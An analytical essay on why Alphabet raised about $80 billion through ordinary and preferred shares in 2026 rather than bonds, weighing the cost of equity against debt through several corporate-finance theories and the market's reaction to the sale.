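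New shareholders get a share of Alphabet's profit instead of interest. Net income is currently a poor measure of that profit because it includes gains and losses on Alphabet's holdings in other companies. It reached $112 billion in the second quarter, when those holdings gained $99 billion before tax. In the third quarter it was $26 billion, after an $8.7 billion loss on such holdings, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating profit is steadier. It was about $138 billion in the twelve months before the sale, or $112 billion after tax, which is $9.21 a share.

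| What Alphabet sells | Billions raised | Cost in the first year | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 50.0 | 5% interest, after tax | 2.02 |
| Ordinary shares | 30.7 | Profit on 87.1 million shares | 0.80 |
| Preferred stock | 19.25 | 6.25% dividend, not deductible | 1.20 |
| Both kinds of shares | 50.0 | | 2.00 |

On this measure, equity and debt cost the same. If Alphabet had raised the whole $50 billion by selling ordinary shares, equity would have looked much cheaper, at $1.3 billion a year. Investors were paying about 38 times Alphabet's yearly operating profit after tax, so each $100 of new shares took only $2.60 of yearly profit from existing shareholders.

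*The theory and practice of corporate finance* (Graham and Harvey, 2001) surveyed 392 chief financial officers and found that diluting earnings per share was their most common concern when they considered issuing stock.

But that comparison covers only one year. The interest would stay at $2.5 billion a year until Alphabet repaid the bonds, while shareholders' portion of the profit grows with the business. If profit per share grows by 15% a year, the $0.8 billion becomes $1.6 billion after five years and $3.2 billion after ten. Investors would not have paid 38 times earnings unless they expected those earnings to grow.

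### The return shareholders expect

No contract states what return shareholders require, so analysts estimate it. They usually start with the yield on government bonds and add a premium for the risk of owning shares, which they scale up for riskier companies and down for safer ones. In the spring, the valuation firm Kroll (2026) recommended a premium of 5 percentage points for US shares. Long-term US government bonds yielded about 4.8% in February, judging by the price of Alphabet's 40-year bond. Shareholders would therefore require a return of about 10% a year on a share of average risk.

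NYU Stern's *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026) puts the cost of equity for advertising companies at a similar 9.35%, compared with 3.97% for their debt after tax. The comparison with Alphabet is rough because debt makes up 29% of those companies' capital but only about 2% of Alphabet's, and more debt makes shares riskier.

The buyers of $50 billion of shares expect to earn 9.5%, or $4.75 billion, a year, mostly from a rising share price. That is more than twice the after-tax interest on the same amount of bonds. Semafor noted that finance chiefs typically raise equity last.

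The preferred stock also costs Alphabet more than the 6.25% dividend. For each $1,000 preferred share, Alphabet paid the banks almost $10, according to its prospectus (Alphabet, 2026), and spent about $53 on the capped call, which left about $938 to use. If Class A shares end up between $355 and $533 in 2029, Alphabet will in effect have paid about 9% a year for that money, close to the return that ordinary shareholders expect. If they end up at $300, it will have paid about 3.5% a year, roughly the after-tax cost of a three-year bond. The preferred stock is therefore clearly cheaper than debt only if the shares end up below $300.

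Selling the securities also cost money. The banks' margin and the discounts to the market price together came to about 2% of the money raised. Bonds cost less to sell. Selling costs raised the effective interest rate on the February dollar bonds by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

### What the shares could cost by 2036

The actual cost of equity depends on how the shares perform. The table below assumes that Alphabet raised all $50 billion by selling ordinary shares at the June price, and compares that with a ten-year bond at 5%. It also assumes that Alphabet would borrow more at the same rate to cover the interest, so that the whole cost of the bond falls in 2036. After tax, the debt would grow by 4.05% a year to $74.3 billion.

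| What happens to Alphabet's shares | New shareholders' stake in 2036 | Cost of the bond | Extra cost of equity | Per old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They return 15% a year | $202.3 billion | $74.3 billion | $128.0 billion | $10.56 |
| They return 10% a year | $129.7 billion | $74.3 billion | $55.4 billion | $4.57 |
| They return 5% a year | $81.4 billion | $74.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $0.59 |
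| AI fails and they halve | $25.0 billion | $74.3 billion | −$49.3 billion | −$4.07 |

The break-even return is 4.05% a year. Equity turns out cheaper than debt if a Class A share bought in June 2026 is worth less than about $528 in June 2036, counting reinvested dividends. The break-even return would be 3.9% at February's interest rate and 4.4% at August's.

Equity therefore costs more than debt in most of the outcomes shareholders hope for. If the shares could only either return 10% a year or lose half their value, the chance of the loss would have to be at least 53% for equity to cost less on average. Hardly anyone would have paid $355 for a share with those odds.

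But the timing of the gains and losses also matters. In the 15% case, each old share is worth about $1,430, and its owner has lost $10.56, or 0.7%, because Alphabet sold equity instead of borrowing. If the shares halve, each is worth about $177, and the sale has saved its owner $4.07, or 2.3%. Like insurance, which also costs its buyers money on average, the sale costs Alphabet's old shareholders money when their shares do well and saves them money when their shares do badly.

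### Modigliani and Miller: no free lunch from debt

Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller argued in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (1958) that a company can't raise its value by choosing cheap debt over expensive equity. They assumed a market with no taxes or bankruptcy costs, in which everyone has the same information and investors can borrow on the same terms as companies. They also assumed that the company makes the same investments however it pays for them.

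The invented company with 30 shares shows why. It needed $100 for a project, and its old owners ended up with $495 or $195 if it borrowed, and $450 or $225 if it sold ten shares. If it sells the shares but the old owners would have preferred debt, they can borrow $100 themselves at 5% and buy all ten. They then own the whole company and owe $105, which leaves them with $495 or $195, the same as if the company had borrowed. So they have no reason to pay extra for a company that borrows for them.

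Cheap debt also makes the existing shares riskier, so shareholders require a higher return on them:

return on shares = return on the business + (return on the business − interest rate) × debt ÷ equity

Suppose investors require a 9.5% return on Alphabet's business. If Alphabet borrowed $50 billion at 5% instead of selling shares, the return required on that money would be 4.5 percentage points lower, a saving of $2.25 billion a year. But under the formula, the debt would also raise the return required by owners of Alphabet's existing shares by about 0.05 percentage points. Those shares were worth about $4.3 trillion, so the increase would also come to $2.25 billion a year, cancelling the saving.

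Most of the $55 billion in the table is therefore what the old shareholders can expect to pay others for carrying part of their risk, rather than a loss in any useful sense.

Alphabet's choice isn't evidence for or against Modigliani and Miller's theory, because under their assumptions a company may choose either debt or equity. Those assumptions clearly don't hold in practice, but breaking them seems to have modest effects for most companies. *The Net Benefits to Leverage* (Korteweg, 2010) estimated from share and bond prices that debt added up to 5.5% to the value of the median company. The other four theories each drop one or more of the assumptions.

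### Tax savings against the cost of trouble

The trade-off theory also accounts for taxes and bankruptcy. Companies can deduct interest but not dividends, so each extra dollar of debt saves some tax. It also makes financial trouble more likely, and a company in trouble loses customers and good employees and pays more in legal fees. A company should therefore borrow until the expected cost of trouble from another dollar of debt equals the tax it saves.

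Alphabet gave up a tax saving of about $480 million a year by selling shares instead of borrowing. In return, it avoided adding to its risk of financial distress, a benefit that is harder to measure. Andrade and Kaplan, in *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?* (1998), studied 31 companies that had borrowed heavily in buyouts and similar deals and then struggled. They estimated that the financial trouble itself cost 10% to 20% of a company's value.

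Based on Alphabet's value of $4.3 trillion, serious financial trouble would cost it $430 billion to $860 billion. To cancel out the tax saving, another $50 billion of debt would have had to raise the chance of such trouble by about 6 to 11 in 10,000 each year. That increase seems too large for a company that would still have earned 25 times its interest bill. The estimate also favors equity by overstating the cost of trouble, because Alphabet would be worth far less than $4.3 trillion by the time it got into trouble.

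So the deal is hard to reconcile with the trade-off theory, which predicts that Alphabet would have borrowed. The preferred stock is especially hard to reconcile with it, because Alphabet promised fixed payments that it can't deduct from its taxable income.

Companies like Alphabet have long puzzled supporters of the theory. In *How Big Are the Tax Benefits of Debt?* (2000), Graham found that large, profitable companies with little risk of financial trouble borrowed cautiously, even though they had the most to gain from debt. The typical company could have doubled its tax savings by borrowing more. Taxes do have some effect on borrowing. In *As certain as debt and taxes* (2015), Heider and Ljungqvist found that companies borrowed more after US states raised corporate taxes, but didn't reduce their debt after tax cuts.

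Lenders' taxes and the risk of borrowing too much make Alphabet's choice of equity look less strange. Lenders pay income tax on interest, usually at a higher rate than shareholders pay on capital gains, and they demand higher interest to make up for it, which offsets part of the company's tax saving. In Graham's estimates, allowing for this cut the total benefit of debt from 9.7% of a company's value to as little as 4.3%. *The Cost of Debt* (van Binsbergen, Graham and Yang, 2010) found that having too much debt costs a company more than having too little, so a company that can't predict its spending for the next few years has a reason to borrow less.

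### What buyers read into a share sale

In *Corporate financing and investment decisions when firms have information that investors do not have* (1984), Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf dropped the assumption that everyone has the same information. They assumed instead that managers know what the company is worth, that investors can only estimate it, and that managers act for the existing shareholders.

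Suppose investors think a share is equally likely to be worth $8 or $12, so they would pay $10. Managers who know it is worth $12 would give away $2 on each new share, so they may drop a good project rather than sell, while managers who know it is worth $8 are happy to sell. Investors realize this, so they take a sale as bad news and offer something closer to $8. A safe bond avoids the problem because the lender gets the same repayment either way. Managers should therefore follow what economists call the pecking order, spending cash first, then borrowing, and selling shares only as a last resort.

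Alphabet broke the order by selling shares while it still had plenty of cash and room to borrow. The sale was also costly if the shares were worth more than their market price. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* valued them at $433 each. If that valuation was right, the sale transferred almost $7 billion from existing shareholders to the buyers of new ordinary shares, more than the tax savings Alphabet could plausibly have lost over ten years by not borrowing instead.

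Research supports the theory's claim that investors treat share sales as bad news, but the evidence that companies follow the order is mixed. *Equity issues and offering dilution* (Asquith and Mullins, 1986) found that the share prices of industrial companies fell by about 3% on average when they announced a share sale. Shyam-Sunder and Myers (1999) found that the order explained borrowing well in a sample of 157 companies. But *Testing the pecking order theory of capital structure* (Frank and Goyal, 2003) found that, in a much broader group, share sales tracked companies' need for outside money more closely than borrowing did. *Financing decisions* (Fama and French, 2005) estimated that more than half of companies violated the order in a typical year.

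Myers allowed for an exception to the theory in *The Capital Structure Puzzle* (1984). A company that expects to need a lot of money later may sell shares early, while investors are calm, and save its borrowing capacity for a time when it could sell shares only on poor terms. Alphabet was facing a much larger budget in 2027, so the deal fits the theory far better with this exception than without it. But the exception makes the theory harder to disprove, because nearly every company that sells shares can point to something it may want to buy later.

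### Debt that blocks the next good project

Myers had described a different danger, which economists call debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). If the invented company borrowed, its project failed and its old business shrank to $80, it would still owe $105. A $10 repair would be certain to add $20 to the company's value, but the company would then be worth $100, and the lender would take all of it. The owners would pay $10 and get nothing back, so they would not make the repair.

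The problem arises only when lenders are likely to lose money and can't easily agree to accept less than they are owed. Because companies know this in advance, those whose value depends mostly on future projects should borrow less than those with steady businesses and buildings they can sell.

More of Alphabet's value depended on growth than its profits suggest. If its after-tax operating profit stayed at $112 billion forever, it would be worth about $1.2 trillion to an investor who wanted a 9.5% annual return. The market valued it at $4.3 trillion, so nearly three quarters of its value rested on growth. Myers's argument correctly predicts that such a company would have little debt and be willing to sell shares.

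Debt overhang is much less convincing as an explanation of this $50 billion. Even with the extra bonds, Alphabet's debt would have been only about 3.5% of its market value, and no shareholder would have turned down a good project because the benefit might go to lenders. That would happen only if AI failed badly after several more years of heavy borrowing.

Later research supports this. *Leverage, investment, and firm growth* (Lang, Ofek and Stulz, 1996) found that companies with more debt grew more slowly, but only if investors saw few good opportunities in them. Debt did not seem to hold back companies that investors valued highly, as they valued Alphabet in June. *Debt Overhang, Rollover Risk, and Corporate Investment* (Kalemli-Özcan, Laeven and Moreno, 2022) did find overhang after the financial crisis, when European companies with more debt cut their investment by more.

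### Selling when the price is high

Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler proposed a simpler rule in *Market Timing and Capital Structure* (2002), that companies sell shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low. Like Myers and Majluf, they assume that managers sometimes know better than the market what the shares are worth. But they also assume that investors don't fully recognize a sale as a sign that the shares are overpriced, so the old shareholders can profit from it. Baker and Wurgler found that companies that had raised money when their market values were high still had less debt a decade later.

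Alphabet's record looks like a textbook case of market timing, since it sold new shares in June 2026 for almost twice the average price it paid in its 2025 buybacks. The later fall in the share price fits too. The shares were trading at $289.95 after the third-quarter results (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*) and had recovered only to about $300 in November (*Alphabet Aktie*, 2026). At $290, the new ordinary shares would have raised about $5.5 billion less than Alphabet received for them.

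A fall after the sale doesn't prove that the shares were overpriced in June, or that anyone at Alphabet thought so. Morningstar's $433 estimate is evidence against this, and the capped call is weaker evidence against it. A company confident it could time the market also probably wouldn't have bought back shares one year and issued them the next, unless its view of the price had changed a great deal.

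Researchers disagree about why companies that sell additional shares tend to have low returns afterward, a pattern found across thousands of companies. Loughran and Ritter, in *The New Issues Puzzle* (1995), found that American companies that did so returned only 7% a year over the next five years, compared with 15% for similar-sized companies that didn't. This could mean that they sold shares when the price was too high. But Lyandres, Sun and Zhang, in *The New Issues Puzzle: Testing the Investment-Based Explanation* (2008), attributed about three quarters of the gap to heavy investment. Companies that invest heavily, as Alphabet was doing, tend to have low returns afterward whether or not they sell shares.

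The effect of market timing on debt also may not last. *How Persistent Is the Impact of Market Timing on Capital Structure?* (Alti, 2006) found that companies that went public in hot markets sold more shares than others, but the effect on their debt vanished within two years. *Seasoned equity offerings, market timing, and the corporate lifecycle* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, 2010) found that about 63% of companies selling additional shares would otherwise have run out of cash by the following year. Alphabet was in no such danger, so a shortage of cash is a less likely explanation for its sale than for most others.

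Whether equity was a good deal for the old shareholders depends more on the share price than on taxes or fees. If the market overvalued the ordinary shares by 10% in June, the old shareholders gained about $2.8 billion from the new ones, enough to cover almost six years of the tax savings lost by not borrowing. If the market undervalued the shares by 10%, the old shareholders lost about $3.4 billion.

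## Which explanations of the choice fit the evidence?

Alphabet most likely sold shares in June so that it could still borrow heavily for a much larger budget in 2027. A high share price made the sale more attractive, and the ATM program let the company stop spending cash on employees' taxes. The board's deliberations are not public, so anything beyond the reasons Alphabet gave is an inference from its finances and the timing.

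### What Alphabet said

In a June presentation to investors, published by Google, chief financial officer Ashkenazi called the sale a "strategic proactive move" to improve Alphabet's financial flexibility. She said the company wanted plenty of ready cash, access to different sources of funding and "prudent leverage", and would pay for its investments with a balance of operating cash flow, debt and equity. Alphabet (2026) similarly announced a plan to fund investments "in a balanced way" while keeping a healthy balance sheet.

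Almost any mix of debt and equity could count as balanced, so these statements rule out few explanations. "Proactive" is a little more informative because it implies that Alphabet did not need the money yet. That fits its finances, since it could have covered its spending for the rest of 2026 without selling shares.

On Alphabet's July earnings call (Alphabet, 2026), Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Ashkenazi more directly what mix of debt and equity she considered best and how she viewed the cost of each. She said Alphabet looked first at how much it could fund from operating cash flow, then at debt, and most recently at equity. She added that after a year of heavy borrowing, the company wanted a resilient balance sheet as well as growth, and that it had no plans at that point to return to the equity markets, apart from the ATM program. She did not answer the question about cost.

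Ashkenazi did not name a limit on debt, a credit rating that Alphabet wanted to keep or a view of the share price, either in that answer or in the June presentation. Her silence is little evidence of motive, because a finance chief who called the shares expensive while selling them would wreck the sale and probably face lawsuits, and a promise about ratings would restrict the company's later choices.

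The October results added little about financing. According to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, Ashkenazi said more details on capex would come in the fourth quarter. Pichai, the chief executive, emphasized that revenue was running at half a trillion dollars a year.

The table ranks seven explanations by how much of the choice each accounts for. The ranking is a judgment, and several of the explanations could be true at once.

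| Explanation | What it could explain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Saving borrowing room for 2027 | The $50 billion raised in June | Fairly strong |
| Replacing cash spent on employees' taxes | The ATM program | Strong, but for that part only |
| Paying for risky equipment with money that need not be repaid | The $50 billion | Moderate |
| Selling while the share price was high | The $50 billion and its timing | Moderate |
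| Tiring bond investors | The preference for shares over bonds | Weak for June, better for 2027 |
| Getting ahead of other companies' listings | Only the date | Weak |
| Winning Berkshire's endorsement | At most Berkshire's $10 billion | Very weak |

### Saving room to borrow in 2027

Alphabet forecast its larger 2027 budget on its April earnings call, about a month before it announced the share sale. Borrowing the $50 billion instead would have used about a quarter of Alphabet's room below S&P's threshold.

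Alphabet also had reason to doubt its own budgets. It started 2025 expecting to spend about $75 billion on capex but spent $91 billion. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026, Ashkenazi explained that demand had been higher than expected, and that when builders finish a data center early, the company also buys the chips for it early (Alphabet, 2026). If Alphabet overshot a $300 billion budget by the same proportion, it would need about $65 billion more, which is more than it raised in June.

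According to the blog Live in the Future, the research firm MoffettNathanson did not expect the business to cover the difference soon, predicting very little free cash flow over the next few years.

The main weakness of this explanation is that Alphabet would probably have had enough room to borrow even with a $300 billion budget. The sale makes sense as protection against a bad year, or a budget even larger than analysts expected, but it was not necessary. Ashkenazi came close to giving this reason in July, when she said Alphabet looked at its needs for "the next year and multiple years out", but she never said it was saving its borrowing room.

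Alphabet's 2027 budget will be a good test of whether it sold shares to save borrowing capacity for that year. If capex stays near $200 billion, or if Alphabet restarts large buybacks, it will not have needed the capacity it saved. A second big share sale while its debt was still low would also count against this explanation, because Alphabet should be borrowing by then instead. Its behavior so far fits the explanation, since Rijo reported that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026.

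### Why not spend the cash first?

The strongest objection is that Alphabet had $127 billion of cash and securities at the end of March. INDmoney's *Google Is Sitting On $127 Billion In Cash* said the obvious question was why such a profitable company was raising outside money at all. Spending the cash would have avoided selling shares below the market price, paying bank fees and diluting shareholders. Yet when Ashkenazi listed Alphabet's sources of funding in July, she mentioned operating cash flow, debt and equity, but not the cash it already had.

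Alphabet holds part of its cash to pay suppliers and builders and to cover swings in working capital. Cash also lets the company make large purchases quickly, as it did with Wiz in March, and covers guarantees that other companies may call on. Holding cash reassures lenders, because spending it raises net leverage just as borrowing does.

The next table shows an estimate of when Alphabet would have run out of money if it had sold no more shares or bonds after May. The estimate assumes operating cash flow of $200 billion in 2027, $41 billion for dividends and employees' taxes, no acquisitions that year, and spending spread evenly across the months.

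| Estimate of cash left at the end of 2026 | Runs out with 2027 capex of $250 billion | Runs out with 2027 capex of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $93 billion, as it looked on 1 June | Early January 2028 | Late August 2027 |
| $72 billion, after the second quarter's private investments | Mid-October 2027 | Early July 2027 |
| $57 billion, using results through September | Mid-August 2027 | Late May 2027 |

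The last row starts from the $242.5 billion of cash and securities that Alphabet reported for the end of June. It leaves out $87.1 billion of listed shares in other companies and the money from the share sale, then subtracts the actual third-quarter shortfall and the expected fourth-quarter one. (Alphabet's SpaceX stake alone was worth $94 billion, so part of it presumably falls outside the $242.5 billion.)

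No large company would let its cash fall to zero. If Alphabet had wanted to keep at least $50 billion, about what it spent on capex in the third quarter, the $57 billion in the last row would have fallen to that minimum in January 2027 with a $300 billion budget.

Spending the cash first would therefore have delayed the choice between debt and equity by a few months to a year and a half. In that time Alphabet would have learned more about demand for AI, and if demand had disappointed, it might have cut its budget and never needed the $50 billion. But its supply contracts would have limited those cuts, and it might have had to raise money with little cash left, just when falling demand was making lenders and shareholders nervous.

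The objection refutes any claim that Alphabet needed equity in 2026. It is a weaker argument against the idea that the company wanted to enter 2027 with plenty of cash and moderate debt, though more patient managers could reasonably have waited.

Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst quoted by Gerut, wrote in October that Alphabet was paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". But the company's cash already belonged to its shareholders, and the money raised in June came from new ones.

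### Taxes explain the ATM program

Alphabet said the ATM program was mainly for employees' taxes. Morningstar considered the $30 billion intended for those taxes an administrative change and told investors that $50 billion was the number that mattered.

But calling the change administrative doesn't explain why Alphabet made it in 2026, or why it leaves the company with up to $30 billion more cash. Alphabet likely made it because the tax bill had nearly doubled in a year, just as cash was getting scarce. The program therefore probably has the same purpose as the June sale, which is to reduce how much Alphabet has to borrow.

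How long the program lasts will help show whether this is right. If Alphabet goes back to paying the taxes with cash once free cash flow recovers, the shortage of cash was probably the real reason, since a purely administrative improvement would still be worth keeping. Sales well above the tax bill would suggest that the program had become a general way to raise money. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, according to Rijo, almost certainly all through the program. That is well within the $30 billion.

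### Risky equipment and patient money

Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, began *Google Needs More Money* (2026) by recalling that the stock market once existed to raise money for companies to build things. Railroad founders sold shares to pay for the tracks. American railroads also borrowed heavily, and after the panic of 1893, companies that ran about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Their tracks could still carry trains, but traffic was too low to cover the interest on their debt.

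Alphabet could face a similar problem if it buys chips and demand for AI then falls short. According to BTW Media, the company bears the risk that equipment goes into use before there is enough profitable demand. New shareholders share that risk, and Alphabet doesn't have to repay them by a set date. This fits Ashkenazi's comment that Alphabet wanted a resilient balance sheet.

The short life of chips, which people sometimes cite as another reason, is mostly an argument for short bonds. Ashkenazi did say in March that Alphabet's depreciation had risen from about $15 billion in 2024 to about $21 billion in 2025. But if servers last six years, a company can pay for them with a six-year bond and repay it by the time it scraps them. Alphabet's February bonds ran much longer than that on average, so it evidently didn't try to match its debt to the life of its servers.

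The risk argument is better, but it doesn't apply equally to everything Alphabet buys. In March, Ashkenazi described investments ranging from those with fairly certain near-term returns to early experiments. Alphabet planned to give Google Cloud about half or a little more of its computing power for machine learning in 2026, and many of Cloud's customers have signed contracts. A company that matched its funding to risk would borrow for Cloud's share and use equity for the experiments. Alphabet pooled the money, so outsiders can't tell whether its managers reasoned this way.

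If Alphabet raised equity for resilience, it should raise more as its budget and bets grow. Ashkenazi said in July that Alphabet had no plans to raise equity beyond the ATM program. That doesn't refute the explanation, since $50 billion may be all the protection Alphabet wanted. But the explanation would be hard to believe if Alphabet paid for most of a $300 billion budget with long-term bonds.

### Was the share price too good to miss?

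Alphabet was worth about $2 trillion in March 2025, when investors worried that AI chatbots would take users away from Google Search. In his conversation with Ashkenazi, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley put its value a year later at almost $4 trillion. Operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was only 30% higher than a year earlier, so more than half of the rise in value between March 2025 and March 2026 came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. By June 2026 Alphabet was worth about $4.4 trillion.

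The higher price reduced the number of shares Alphabet had to sell. It sold 87 million ordinary shares in June. At $189, the average price it paid for its own shares in 2025, it would have had to sell about 162 million to raise the same amount.

Nikolay Stoykov, managing partner of the broker Alaric Securities, argued in *Alphabet (GOOG) Is Raising $80 Billion. But Why Equity?* (2026) that a share price near its all-time high also made the sale easier. Companies often protect existing shareholders by offering them new shares first, in a rights offering. Stoykov wrote that because the price was so high, Alphabet had little need to do this and faced little criticism from shareholders.

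But selling shares at a high price benefited Alphabet's existing shareholders only if the market was overestimating the company. If Alphabet's prospects really had doubled, they gained nothing from selling at twice the earlier price, because each new share also gave its buyer a claim on twice as much future profit.

It is hard to find evidence that the market was overpricing Alphabet's shares. On 2 June they traded at 26.7 times the profit expected over the following year, in the middle of the range for the seven largest American technology companies listed by MoneyWeek. Meta was the cheapest at 19.1, while Amazon was at 31.2 and Apple at 32.1. The whole group may have been overpriced, but Alphabet did not stand out within it. Morningstar valued the shares above their market price and Alphabet bought capped calls, which also suggests that the price was not too high.

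The modest size of the sale is also evidence against pure opportunism. Managers convinced that Alphabet was badly overpriced could have sold far more than about 1% of it, and might also have used its shares to pay for acquisitions.

A weaker version of the explanation is quite believable. Alphabet's managers may have thought $355 was a fair price and still been much happier to sell at that price than at $189. What they do after the share price falls, as it did in October, may provide evidence. If they are trying to sell high and buy low, they should return to buybacks when they think the shares are cheap. Another large sale at a much lower price would suggest that Alphabet was selling because it needed money.

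### Were bond investors getting tired?

By August 2026 Alphabet had sold more than $114 billion of debt since the start of 2025, the most of any AI-related borrower, according to The Next Web. The hyperscalers sold nearly 80% more bonds in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Semafor reported that Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan expected AI companies to issue up to $1.5 trillion of bonds in the coming years. A finance chief who saw those forecasts in May had good reason to raise money elsewhere before lenders became reluctant.

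Alphabet's bond sales in February and August give little sign that investors were reluctant to lend to it in June. The August sale is imperfect evidence, because the new equity had made Alphabet a safer borrower by then.

Somewhat higher yields would not have made bonds a bad choice either. An extra percentage point of interest on $50 billion of bonds would have cost Alphabet about $400 million a year after tax, and the bonds would still have cost far less than the return that new shareholders expect.

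Oracle also planned to raise up to $25 billion from equity and similar securities in 2026, and Amazon had hinted that it might sell shares, according to Semafor. Oracle's credit rating is much lower than Alphabet's, which gives it an obvious reason to avoid more debt, so Amazon would be a better comparison. If Amazon sold shares while lenders were still competing for its bonds, the size of the companies' budgets would be a more likely explanation for the share sales than a shortage of lenders.

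The records of Alphabet's May bond sales could settle much of this. If they showed that lenders asked for clearly higher spreads than in February while other highly rated companies paid the same as before, investor fatigue would rank higher as an explanation. For now, it works best as a worry about 2027, which makes it one reason to save borrowing room.

### Getting ahead of Anthropic and SpaceX

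Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, confidentially filed to list its shares on 1 June, the day Alphabet announced its sale. Investors had last valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Its rival OpenAI was reportedly preparing to file too. The Next Web's *Alphabet just raised $85 billion for AI* describes the timing as "not coincidental". SpaceX had listed by the end of June, when Alphabet counted its SpaceX stake among its marketable securities.

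Large listings can compete for the same money. To buy $1 billion of Anthropic shares, a fund might sell some of its Alphabet shares or not buy new ones. Funds that track an index face a similar choice when a huge company joins it. Alphabet may therefore have preferred to sell its new shares before these listings.

This can explain at most the date of the sale, because a company worried about a crowded stock market could sell bonds instead. The usual calendar explains the date just as well. Companies tend to avoid selling shares between the end of a quarter and the publication of their results, since they know figures that buyers don't. Alphabet had reported in April and its next quarter ended on 30 June, so early June was a natural time to sell.

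Alphabet also could not have put together such a deal in response to a filing made the same day, because it had already negotiated with Berkshire and prepared long legal documents. The filing could have influenced the deal only if Alphabet anticipated it, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

The explanation fits SpaceX even less well. At the end of June, Alphabet's stake in SpaceX was worth about three times as much as the ordinary shares Alphabet had sold that month. If investors' money was scarce, selling first would have left less of it for SpaceX. A 1% lower SpaceX share price would have reduced the value of Alphabet's stake by $940 million, while a 1% higher price for its own shares would have raised only about $300 million more.

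The explanation would be stronger if a banker or executive who worked on the sale said that Alphabet brought it forward because of the listings. It would fail if Alphabet had set the date before those companies' plans were known.

### Did Alphabet want Berkshire's approval?

Berkshire is known for avoiding expensive technology shares, so its $10 billion purchase probably reassured other investors. Berkshire agreed to invest before the public sale began, and demand in that sale was strong enough that Alphabet enlarged it.

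Companies that badly need Berkshire's endorsement have paid a lot for it. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, Goldman Sachs sold Berkshire $5 billion of preferred stock with a 10% dividend and included options to buy Goldman shares. Alphabet sold Berkshire ordinary shares on much the same terms as the public got, so it either got the endorsement very cheaply or didn't think the endorsement was worth paying for.

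Berkshire's endorsement helped Alphabet sell the shares, but it is a poor explanation for why Alphabet issued them. Berkshire had started buying Alphabet stock while the company was still buying back its own shares, so Alphabet already had the endorsement without selling new ones.

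## How did shareholders and lenders react?

Alphabet lost about $175 billion of market value on the day after it announced the sale, more than twice the $80 billion it planned to raise. Investors still ordered more of the new securities than the company had offered. Dilution explains less than half of the fall, even on the harshest assumptions. The rest probably came from a mix of worry about AI spending, doubts about the share price and ordinary market movement. Lenders benefited because the new money made their loans safer, but they can't have gained more than a few billion dollars.

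### A falling price and eager buyers

Alphabet announced the sale on Monday 1 June, after the stock market closed. Semafor reported an initial fall of 1.8% in the shares, and Traders Union's *Alphabet declines amid $80 billion share issuance and AI investments* (2026) reported a fall of nearly 3% before trading opened on Tuesday. Class A shares ended Tuesday at $361.85, down 3.86%, according to *Alphabet’s $80 Billion Equity Blitz* (2026). The later prices in the table come from Traders Union, the news site Parameter and MarketBeat's *Alphabet's $80 Billion Offering* (2026).

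| Date | Class A share price | Change since the 1 June close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, close | about $376 | – |
| 2 June, close | $361.85 | −3.9% |
| 4 June | $357.94 | −4.9% |
| 10 June, open | $364.26 | −3.2% |
| Around 23 June | $346.66 | −7.9% |

Before the news, the shares were already at $376, 8% below their highest price of the past year, $408.61. Buyers in the public sale, who paid $355.20 a share, were up 2.6% on 10 June and down 2.4% two weeks later.

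Pichai, the chief executive, said on X that investors had ordered more than the company was offering, The Next Web reported, and Alphabet enlarged the sale. Demand can be strong even when the price falls, because the banks' job is to find a price at which they can sell all the shares. Orders exceeded the shares on offer at $355.20, which was 5.6% below Monday's close of about $376, but demand at the higher price is unknown.

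The banks bought all the extra stock their options allowed, another sign that the price was holding up. Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*, citing data from LSEG, calls the underwritten part the largest sale of additional stock by a listed company in US history. Alphabet sold that much at less than 2% below the day's closing price, which suggests that demand was real, even if some investors had padded their orders.

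### Why dilution can't explain $175 billion

Before the announcement, Alphabet's 12.1 billion shares were worth about $4.54 trillion, and 3.86% of that is $175 billion.

Alphabet received cash for the new shares, so dilution cost existing shareholders only the amount by which the buyers underpaid. The public and Berkshire together paid about $1.9 billion less for their ordinary shares than Monday's closing prices, which is about 1% of the fall in Alphabet's market value.

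If investors had expected Alphabet to waste every dollar it raised, the company would still have been worth $4.54 trillion but would have had about 1.8% more shares, so each share should have lost about 1.7% of its value. The actual fall was more than twice that.

### What else could have moved the price?

Investors may have taken the sale as a sign that Alphabet's managers thought the shares were expensive. Berkshire's price for Class A shares, 6.5% below Monday's close, could have reinforced that suspicion. Morningstar instead inferred that Berkshire, a famously patient investor, saw room for the shares to rise from about $350. Both readings are possible, but only the first would have given holders a reason to sell at $376.

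Investors may also have concluded that Alphabet would spend more than they had thought. Michael Nathanson, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, told Barron's that the sale might signal a "meaningfully bigger capital spending push" than Alphabet's forecast of a significant increase in 2027 implied, according to Live in the Future. Alphabet only repeated its April forecasts on 1 June, so this was a guess, though a reasonable one. Even if each extra dollar created only 50 cents of value, investors would have had to expect another $350 billion of spending for this to explain the whole fall.

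The ATM program could also have lowered the share price. Spread over the second half of the year, $40 billion of sales comes to roughly $320 million a day, or fewer than a million shares, while investors normally trade tens of millions of Alphabet shares a day. The loss of Alphabet as a regular buyer of its own stock may have mattered more. Semafor noted that the company had bought back an average of $14 billion a quarter over five years. But investors already knew that it had bought none in the first quarter, so they learned from the sale only that buybacks were unlikely to return soon.

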